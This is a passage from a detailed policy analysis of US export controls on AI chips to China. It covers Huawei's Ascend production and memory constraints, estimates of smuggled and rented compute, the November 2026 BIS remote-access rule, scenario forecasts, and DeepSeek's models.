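More than 40% of this compute depends on foreign memory that Washington has tried to keep out of China. Chips with Chinese HBM provide about 14%, and that may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the maker of the HBM it sells under its own brand. Epoch also describes its smuggling estimates as speculative, because it inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors.

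Prices also point to a shortage. Reuters' sources, cited in Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio*, said in September 2026 that Huawei had raised the 950DT's price to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20% to 50% more than it had quoted customers less than two months earlier. The cause was the price of HBM, for which Chinese chipmakers were paying grey-market sellers several times what it cost outside China. Chinese buyers who have to take the 950DT instead of Nvidia's H200 pay over a third more than the roughly $27,000 Nvidia had planned to charge, for about half the processing performance.

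Epoch's price comparison now looks too favorable to Huawei. Epoch assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, so a dollar spent on Nvidia bought 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on Huawei, and the same memory bandwidth. With the 950DT at $37,000, a dollar spent on Nvidia buys about 6.3 times the arithmetic and 1.9 times the memory bandwidth.

### Many chips in one system

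Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips so that any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does the same for 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, though each chip's link has less than half the capacity of an Nvidia chip's. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, joins up to 8,192 chips. At full size, its peak speed equals that of about 1,200 Nvidia B300s, or 17 of Nvidia's racks.

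At that size, Huawei can no longer give every chip a full-speed path to every other. It puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the system. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip has to cross shared links that can become congested. How well a job runs depends on whether the software keeps most of its traffic local. Some modern models suit this design because they split their parameters among many "experts" and use only a few for each word, which produces many very small messages. Huawei has not published figures showing how well the system handles heavier traffic.

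Chinese customers are buying these systems. Huawei said in September that customers had installed more than 1,000 of the 910C systems, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). That would take almost 400,000 chips if each system had 384. But linking chips only pools the computing power of those Huawei has already made. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascends, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

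### Software

Developers have been writing for Nvidia's CUDA since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out about twelve years later, and Blablová and Rahman describe its reputation among developers as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has had to send engineers to big customers such as Baidu and Tencent to move their code to CANN. Weak software also leaves some of the hardware's speed unused. The 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's peak speed, but DeepSeek's researchers got only about 60% of the H100's performance from it.

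Training suffers most, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends and went back to Nvidia. ByteDance and Tencent said they would use Huawei's chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. Chinese officials wanted companies to divide the work the same way when the officials offered limited H200 imports in July 2026.

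Export controls do not hold back Huawei's CANN software, and they may be helping it. Nvidia improved CUDA by watching leading AI companies push its chips to the limit and fixing the problems they ran into. Chinese labs that are short of Nvidia chips now give Huawei the same chance to improve CANN, and the Ascend 950 has hardware support for CUDA's style of programming. Epoch thinks this could eventually make CANN competitive, but considers it still years behind.

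### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents of compute in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The most favourable end of Epoch's range for Huawei is 6%. The Institute for Progress, which counts all Chinese and American production, estimated in December 2025 that China would make 1% to 2% as much compute as the United States in 2026.

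McGuire reached a similar figure in a different way. His generous case gives Huawei two million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, and gives Nvidia 6.75 million, of which 80% are Blackwells and 20% are Rubins. The sum is easy to rework with peak TPP scores of 54,000 for a Blackwell B300 and 140,000 for a Rubin:

Huawei: 1 million × 12,000 + 1 million × 8,000 = 20 billion

Nvidia: 5.4 million × 54,000 + 1.35 million × 140,000 ≈ 481 billion

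Huawei's total is about 4% of Nvidia's. To match Nvidia with Ascend 950s alone, it would have to make 60 million of them.

McGuire considered this case very aggressive, partly because it assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate. But Epoch now also estimates 800,000, and IDC, a market research company, puts Huawei's shipments at about 812,000, according to Tom's Hardware. Analysts who favoured the controls had underestimated how many chips Huawei could make, at least while the imported parts lasted. The error barely affects the comparison with Nvidia because the gap is so large.

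Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide output shows how strong a rival Huawei is, but it overstates how much Chinese buyers have lost, because they would never have bought everything Nvidia made. China brought in 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire, and 13% in 2024. If Chinese firms had bought 13% to 20% of Nvidia's compute in 2026, they would have received about 3 million to 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 880,000 would replace between a fifth and 30% of that. The estimate is rough because it treats shares of revenue as shares of compute, and it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon and Alibaba. IDC's figures give Huawei about half of the 1.65 million AI cards that Chinese chipmakers delivered, so the others probably reduce the loss but don't come close to removing it.

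A user who cares mainly about inference loses somewhat less, because the Ascends compare better on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic.

The ban on Nvidia's best chips creates demand for a substitute, and the separate controls on chipmaking machines and memory stop Huawei from meeting it. If Washington dropped only the chip ban, SMIC would still lack extreme ultraviolet machines and CXMT would still be years behind on memory. If it kept the chip ban and dropped the other controls, Chinese firms would go without Nvidia's chips for a while, but Huawei could buy Korean HBM immediately, and much better logic chips once SMIC had installed and mastered the machines.

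### The case that the controls backfired

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* offers the best version of the argument that the controls are building up the industry they were supposed to hold back. China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into chips since 2014 and aimed to supply 70% of its own demand by the end of 2025, but it managed only about 30%, mainly because Chinese companies preferred foreign products, which were better. Subsidies could not persuade chipmakers to risk their production lines on untested Chinese machines when they could buy proven American ones.

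The controls made foreign supply uncertain, and Beijing issued its own orders, including one for telecoms operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. This gave Chinese suppliers reliable customers, which matters a great deal in chipmaking because yields rise with practice, and toolmakers and programmers need users who will find their mistakes. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market was 10% to 15% before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025.

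ITIF says Huawei's research spending has grown proportionally faster than that of Alphabet, Apple or Microsoft, and that the company claimed in 2023 to have replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards. American firms lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024, which might have paid for their own research. Castro adds that shutting out foreign rivals gave Huawei a protected market in which to improve. Nvidia has put its share of China's AI chip market before the sanctions at 95%, and by IDC's figures it had fallen to 55%. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (August 2026) forecast that domestic chips would take nearly 90% of the high-end market in 2026.

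FDD replies that Beijing's push for self-sufficiency began in 2014, before the controls. ITIF's own account supports this, since it says Huawei started preparing for American restrictions in 2012. The reply answers the claim that the controls gave China the idea of self-sufficiency, but it is much weaker against CSIS, which also dates the push to 2014 and argues that it was failing for lack of willing customers. The toolmakers' share jumped after years of little progress, which is good evidence that the controls helped solve that problem.

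The market shares are less convincing as evidence that Chinese firms have found an adequate substitute. The domestic share rises when local products improve, but it also rises when governments block foreign ones, as both Washington and Beijing were doing in 2026. If Chinese firms wanted to buy 4 million H100-equivalents but could get only 1 million, of which 900,000 were Chinese, the domestic share would be 90% even though the firms had only a quarter of the compute they wanted. CSIS also says that the toolmakers' gains probably come from equipment for older kinds of chips. China still lacks the machines that would help Ascend most.

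The harm to American companies is also disputed. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed their innovation.

### Whom refused buyers turned to

Two studies of Chinese firms test the switching claim more directly. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) matches BIS's lists of restricted buyers to a database of who supplies whom. It finds recorded suppliers for 92 listed Chinese entities and compares listed firms with unlisted ones from three years before each listing to three years after.

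The listed firms lost American suppliers and gained Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. They also seem to have bought more from foreign companies outside the reach of the American rules, since the revenues of their existing non-American suppliers rose. The economists give the example of ASML, which kept selling lithography machines to large Chinese firms for years until the Dutch government restricted the sales. The American suppliers did not find new customers to replace the ones they lost. Their share prices fell by an average of 2.5% relative to what overall market movements would predict, a combined loss of $130 billion.

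The database can't show whether this is only a change of supplier, because it records which companies supply which others, not how good the product is or how much of it the buyer receives. A firm that replaced an Nvidia contract with a Huawei contract would have the same number of suppliers even if it got a fifth of the compute.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked at quantities in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, which studies a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with possible military uses. The government had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18, so the researchers could compare Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

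The value of the firms' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5% from its earlier average. Their imports of these products from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign sellers replaced only part of the lost supply. The firms responded by spending 49.1% more on R&D and filing 41.3% more patent applications. The Chinese companies that already supplied them with controlled products more than quadrupled their patent applications in those technologies.

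These results support both sides of the debate. Firms lost foreign goods that they could not fully replace abroad, and the loss set off the kind of domestic effort that CSIS and ITIF describe. The study doesn't show how much of the gap Chinese suppliers filled, because customs records leave out domestic purchases. Patent counts also measure effort, and a company can file many patents without producing a good substitute.

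Neither study covers a case quite like Ascend, in which the controls also restrict the machines and parts needed to make the replacement. Crosignani and colleagues' data on supply relationships end in 2023, before the HBM controls. A Chinese firm that lost an American supplier in 2015 could often turn to a Dutch, Japanese or local one. For advanced HBM, Huawei's remaining options are smugglers and CXMT, because the American rules apply to all three foreign companies that dominate the market.

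### From 2026 to 2030

The evidence for 2026 is fairly clear that Chinese firms have switched suppliers for much of their inference and have also lost capability, because Huawei and its Chinese rivals cannot make enough chips and charge more for the ones they have. Estimates of Huawei's output differ by about a factor of two, but even the highest is far too low to close the gap.

Later years are harder to forecast. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it relies on Chinese HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That would be double the 2026 share for chips with Chinese HBM, which is about 0.5%. The 2026 figure of just under 4% isn't comparable because it also includes chips with foreign memory and chips with no HBM.

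Epoch splits the gap into two parts, and multiplying them gives the total:

2026: 73 times as much usable HBM × 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 200

2028: 11 times as much usable HBM × 9 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 100

China's memory shortage eases quickly in this forecast, as CXMT goes from 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, but Nvidia's chips improve fast enough over the same period to cancel most of the gain. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese memory makers expand much further and Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output and a smaller share of its 2030 output. It would also be at least thirteen times what Huawei makes now, which would matter a great deal to Chinese buyers.

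These forecasts could be too low. SMIC plans to raise its output of 7- and 5-nanometre wafers fivefold in two years, to 100,000 a month, and to reach half a million a month by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei says the Ascend 960, with twice the performance of the 950, will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. CSIS cites reports that scientists in Shenzhen have built an extreme ultraviolet machine with help from former ASML engineers. A contributor to American Affairs, a US policy journal, expects Chinese chipmaking tools to have a dramatic effect on the global industry by the end of the decade. But CEIAS thinks the prototypes are probably far from reliable, and Epoch does not expect Chinese machines to make a difference before 2030. Weak yields could also disrupt Huawei's and SMIC's plans.

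Huawei's other route is to stack one layer of logic on another, which would fit more transistors on a chip without better lithography. It calls this LogicFolding and is trying it first on phone chips, which are small and run cool. According to Epoch's reading of the roadmap, the first folded Ascend will arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to ship stacked chips made with a much finer process.

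The controls are weakest here. China can still freely import most of the machines that bond one layer to another, including those of Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one important type. Chinese customers made up about 27% of Besi's sales in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the final quarter. Export controls do cover most of the tools for cutting and filling the vertical connections between layers, which Huawei will need to improve its yields and go beyond two layers.

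## Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad or smuggle

Chinese firms that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can still use them by renting chips in data centres abroad or buying chips smuggled into China. Either way, they remain dependent on Nvidia, which fits neither the claim that the controls cut them off nor the claim that the controls drive them to Huawei. By one count from April 2026, the two routes supplied about half of all the compute available to Chinese firms.

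### China's compute by source

The count comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to add up every chip that Chinese firms owned or could use remotely.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
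| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

About two-thirds of this compute came from chips that foreign companies designed, nearly all of them American. The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales, but it understates what those chips can do. About 1.5 million H20s make up nearly half of it, and measuring compute in H100-equivalents leaves out the memory bandwidth that makes the H20 useful for inference. Zakaria thinks an H20 may even be better than an H100 for inference.

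The rental figure is the weakest. Zakaria set a range for each cluster he knew Chinese firms were using. The most important is one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. He added ranges for data centres elsewhere, then scaled up the sum to allow for undiscovered clusters.

In the second half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, another analyst, Nick Corvino, also arrived at 2.8 million, but by estimating demand. He estimated that China's AI services and training runs need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then divided that by 20%, the share of all the chips China has bought that he assumed are working at any moment. The match provides limited reassurance because the result depends heavily on that assumption. The same method gives 5.6 million if 10% of the chips are working and 1.9 million if 30% are.

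Later counts are higher. The Institute for Progress put the total at about 4.6 million in October 2026, including about 1 million accessed remotely, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). It forecast 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented. Renting would account for over 40% of that growth, more than Huawei could plausibly add in the same period.

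ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November, uses a new model in which rented chips are only a fifth of China's supply. The rented amount is slightly larger than in April, at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, but the implied supply from all other sources rose from about 1.8 million to about 4.8 million. Some of that increase is new chips, and some must be the change of model.

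The share also depends on what the compute is for. Rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips, so ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute Chinese labs can use to train their most advanced models. This reverses Zakaria's view in April that Chinese firms probably couldn't use the rented pool for large-scale training because data takes too long to travel between China and the data centre. The newer view is more convincing because, in training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside one site, so their distance from the engineers matters little. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. Washington has never allowed sales of Blackwell to China, so the labs must have rented or smuggled them.

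### How many chips smugglers bring in

Nobody records smuggled chips, so every estimate relies on known cases and a guess at how many went undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first method traces chips that leave the legal supply chain. Epoch collected the indictments and press investigations of 2024 and 2025 and found allegations covering about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases make up almost 90% of that computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. In the other, Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips imported by the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed.

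Epoch then lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. The indictment in the Supermicro case explicitly says only that $510 million worth of servers arrived there, although it also describes most of the front company's orders as going to China. Epoch also raises the total because police and journalists miss many cases. Its middle guess is that they find about a quarter of the trade.

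A rough version of the calculation shows how much rests on that quarter. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. With the smaller cases, that makes about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, so:

190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch's own simulation, which draws each input at random from a range thousands of times, gives a median of 530,000 for this method. The rough calculation gives 1.5 million if investigators find only a tenth of the trade, and 190,000 if they find 80%.

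The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling controlled chips is legal. Epoch multiplies its estimate of the number of dealers in 2024, 38 to 150, by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an amount for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median result is 700,000 chips. Epoch combines the results of both methods but gives more weight to the first, because indictments contain specific quantities.

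ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is about a third lower than Epoch's median, mostly because the two assume different mixes of chips. Their chip counts are close, at 378,000 for ChinaTalk and 466,000 for Epoch. But Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about two and a half H100s, and ChinaTalk assumes fewer. Epoch has decent evidence for its assumption. The Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the easiest smuggled chip to buy in mid-2025, and the chips in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases were largely Blackwells.

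Both estimates borrow from a 2024 model by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. They also change a lot with each new case. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment. Epoch published in April, when it knew of $4.6 billion in Nvidia purchases by Megaspeed, and by November the reported figure was at least $7.5 billion. An estimate made today might well be higher.

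Epoch says smuggled chips were about a third of China's compute, against 16% in ChinaTalk's table. Some of that gap exists because Epoch leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. If Epoch's smuggling estimate of 660,000 replaced the one in ChinaTalk's table, the share would be a little over a fifth.

Smuggled chips are also worse value. Epoch notes that they can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and in one case chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. Nvidia will not service them, so ChinaTalk is unsure how well they work in large clusters, where something breaks every day.

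While H20 sales to China were banned in 2025, smugglers brought in about as much raw computing power as the ban had taken away. The Financial Times reported that Chinese buyers got more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips between April and July, which Epoch converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. Before the ban, Nvidia had been selling China roughly 300,000 H20s a quarter, or about 45,000 H100-equivalents. But for inference, 24,000 better chips could not do the work of 300,000 H20s. Some of the smuggled chips would also have come in without the ban.

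### Why Chinese firms could rent what they could not buy

For most of this period, renting chips abroad broke no rule that the US government was enforcing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that a company providing computing capacity is not exporting anything, because it sends the user no goods, software or technology. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it.

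Companies adopted the more permissive interpretation of the rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. Data-centre owners there filled their facilities with the chips for Chinese customers to rent.

BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited this. Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about past data-centre deals contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS's claim could expose the operators to penalties for deals they believed were legal. It also gives anyone challenging the new rule in court a starting point.

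### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know that it gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of TPP, which BIS also uses to rate single chips. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s or about 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) credits the H100 conversion to TechCrunch. The same limit covers companies from the other countries under a US arms embargo.

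Several provisions make the limit harder to evade. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS counts data centres that share workloads as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a cluster among linked buildings. The limit also covers Chinese companies that rent through an intermediary and chips already installed abroad. For example, a data centre in Thailand that buys chips for local customers needs a licence to switch them to a Chinese tenant later. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the centre won't say how, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

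Data centres that were already renting this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. It has not said what criteria it will use for rentals, so it could approve most applications or almost none.

BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on the shipments. The exemption covers only this country requirement, so an American cloud company with a data centre in Indonesia still needs a licence before it uses new chips to rent a Chinese firm computing power above the threshold.

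The biggest exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that decides which products or videos to show a user. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. Systems that generate content don't qualify. To claim the exception, an operator must file a notice with BIS, and the tenant must use the compute for nothing else.

This gap could be large, given who the tenants are. ChinaTalk reports that three sites in Johor hold 94% of the overseas compute Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and that a company called DayOne runs the two largest. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains large AI models, and an inspector looking at a rack of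 Nvidia chips cannot easily tell which of these the chips are being used for.

### How much the rule could take away

ChinaTalk measures the effect in months of delay. If the rule causes Chinese firms to reach in June a level of compute they would otherwise have reached in March, the delay is three months. The model includes only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, because training the most advanced models takes large clusters. It predicts that each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay at the end of 2028. The six months in the article's title therefore correspond to stopping a little over half of the rented compute. ChinaTalk expects the gap between models to be narrower than the gap in compute, because a lab that is behind can learn from the leaders' outputs.

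The Institute for Progress forecasts that Chinese firms will have 8.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. If the rule stopped every rental, they would have about 6 million, a third less. If it stopped half, they would have 7.4 million, or 16% less. At its 2026 rate of output, Huawei would need more than three years to produce the 2.8 million lost if every rental stopped, and Chinese customers are already buying everything it makes.

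The firms' own licence applications also suggest that they had no better alternative. Licensing records that Congress published on 19 November show that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. ChinaTalk calculates that this would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese firms use abroad. Because the chips would have stayed outside China, Beijing's limits on H200 imports would not have applied. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

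Chinese firms have one legal substitute left, which is to rent chips in data centres inside the United States. ChinaTalk reads the rule as not covering these data centres, although it expects BIS to clarify the point. A firm that moved its work from Johor to Virginia would lose little capability and would change only its supplier. The American government would gain some control, because it can order a company in Virginia to cut off a customer much more easily than it can one in Malaysia.

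Whether the rule does much depends on the Commerce Department. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, unusually states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The Commerce Department had reportedly paused an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. Jensen Huang is also back at Nvidia, and ChinaTalk reports that Trump pressed the board into reinstating him about a week after the rule came out.

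### Early effects

The rule had been in force for only about two weeks by early December, so there is little evidence of its effects. Some of the clearest changes had other causes. Shortly before BIS released the rule, Oracle called off a deal that would reportedly have let Tencent use 100,000 chips for five years. According to ChinaTalk, American officials had raised concerns about the deal.

Companies reacted fastest to a different part of the same rule, in which BIS restricted when chip factories and packaging companies can certify for themselves that a Chinese customer's design is not a restricted AI chip. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects most of the phone chips to get through eventually, but BIS now processes licences much more slowly.

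These press reports about contracts and shipments do not show that any Chinese lab has trained a smaller model or delayed a release because of the rule, and claims about models are still forecasts. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Earlier in November, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at about six and a half months. Ahmed attributes the risk to export controls together with a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), so even if the forecast comes true, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay lost rentals caused.

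### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group, a research firm known for its work on China's economy, published estimates on 2 December of how two opposite American policies would affect the compute gap between the United States and China. Rhodium measures the gap as compute installed in the United States divided by all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

Rhodium considers two scenarios up to 2030, each with slow and fast growth in China's own chip production. In the first, Trump makes deals, and Chinese firms may rent American compute, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

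| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese production | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium says strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap, from 6 times to 12. If American compute is about the same in both scenarios, the table implies that Chinese firms would have a little over half as much compute in 2027 under strict enforcement as under the deals, and in 2030 about 30% as much if Chinese production grew slowly or 60% if it grew fast. So the controls on renting and selling chips reduce Chinese firms' compute most when the separate controls on chipmaking machines and memory also work.

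The table also allows a rough test of Castro's argument that controls build up the industry they are meant to hold back. Suppose strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow fast, and deals would have kept it slow. The gap in 2030 is then 5 times under either policy. Washington would have gained a wider lead in 2027 but lost the extra margin by 2030, along with Nvidia's sales and any influence that comes with having Chinese firms as customers. If enforcement has only a small effect on Chinese production, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies would expect, the lead from strict enforcement lasts. For Castro to be right about compute on these figures, enforcement would have to account for more than the whole difference between Rhodium's slow and fast cases, and Beijing was already trying hard to reach the fast one.

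That tests compute in only two years, and a supporter of deals could reply that the rivalry matters most after 2030, when China might be exporting its own chips. The ratios are also uncertain. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that works on AI risk, puts today's American advantage at roughly 16 times, well above Rhodium's 6 or 7, and the two are probably counting different things.

Rhodium thinks neither scenario is likely. It expects that fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who influences Trump will keep Washington from committing to either policy, while Beijing continues to build its own industry.

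### Small buyers and large ones

The controls work quite differently for the many buyers who want a few chips than for firms that want tens of thousands.

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searches Chinese procurement records for restricted chips. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract under which a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, bought four Nvidia A100s for a system to manage communications. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards in a tender for a project on operating container terminals remotely. C4ADS's longer report, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), describes university purchases as one way restricted chips still reach China, alongside shipments through Southeast Asia.

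Records like these do not prove that anyone smuggled the chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers legally acquired about 198,000 A100s before October 2022 and about 121,000 A800s in the following year, and owners can resell them inside China. It hardly matters to a small buyer whether its chips were smuggled, because the legal stock alone could supply thousands of orders of this size and American controls cannot reach it.

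Such orders are useless to a lab that trains large models. Four A100s are worth about 1.3 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, its main model of late 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. Four A100s would need about 250 years to do the same work, compared with 58 days for a cluster of 2,000 H800s.

Large orders are also easier to notice. If investigators discovered one illegal shipment in four, a university that needed a single box of eight chips would have a 75% chance of getting it undetected, and could try again if it failed. A lab that needed 50,000 chips, in lots of 2,000, would have to arrange 25 shipments, and the chance that investigators would miss all of them is 0.75 to the power of 25, or less than one in a thousand. Real shipments are not independent, which makes things worse for the lab, because catching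 a repeat smuggler usually exposes the earlier deals as well. A large order can also attract attention before anyone discovers a crime. One broker's order for 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia.

But investigators often discover smuggling too late to stop it. Epoch counts that broker's chips as diverted despite the inspection, and the Supermicro case involves about 80,000 chips that had already left the legal supply chain when prosecutors brought charges. Investigators may have noticed large-scale smuggling more often than small purchases without stopping much more of it, but they have made it risky for a business to rely on. A lab has to know a year ahead that it will have its chips, in one place and in working order, and renting offered that assurance until November 2026. This is probably why the large Chinese companies put so much effort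 into renting.

The threshold in the November rule separates buyers in the same way. A Chinese university can still rent up to about 750 H100s abroad without anyone applying for a licence. That is far more than most university projects need and enough to repeat V3's final training run in about five months, but it is negligible for ByteDance.

BIS justifies the controls largely by military risk, but an army that wants a few dozen chips to run a finished model on a base, or to analyse images, is the kind of buyer they are least able to stop. The better military argument for the controls is indirect. BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from training and running advanced models that could support weapons development or cyberattacks, and those models come from commercial labs, which need tens of thousands of chips. On that argument, the controls can weaken the Chinese army only as far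 as they hold back the labs' models or the army's ability to run those models on a large scale.

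## Chinese models trained with less computing power

Chinese labs had far less compute than their American rivals in 2026, even counting the chips they rented and smuggled, yet their best models were only months behind. Critics of the controls cite these models as their strongest evidence. Supporters reply that the labs made up for their shortage of chips largely by using American hardware abroad and learning from American models.

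### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, a month later, R1, a version that works through a problem step by step before answering. Both came close to the best American models of the time. According to 80,000 Hours, DeepSeek put V3's computing cost at $5.6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions on a model. Persuasion's *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Rules of AI* reports that Nvidia then lost $593 billion in market value in one day.

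DeepSeek calculated its $5.6 million figure by pricing the 2.788 million GPU-hours of V3's final training run at a rental rate of $2 each. The figure excludes earlier research and test runs, as well as the cost of buying the chips. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, called it "categorically false" because the infrastructure for such work typically costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Both numbers can be right, since a company may have to spend hundreds of millions before it can do a final run for $5.6 million.

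V3 is also weak evidence about the controls in force today, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which the first version of the controls allowed.

R1's origins are disputed. David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change DeepSeek itself made to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successful attempts.

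### Getting more from each chip

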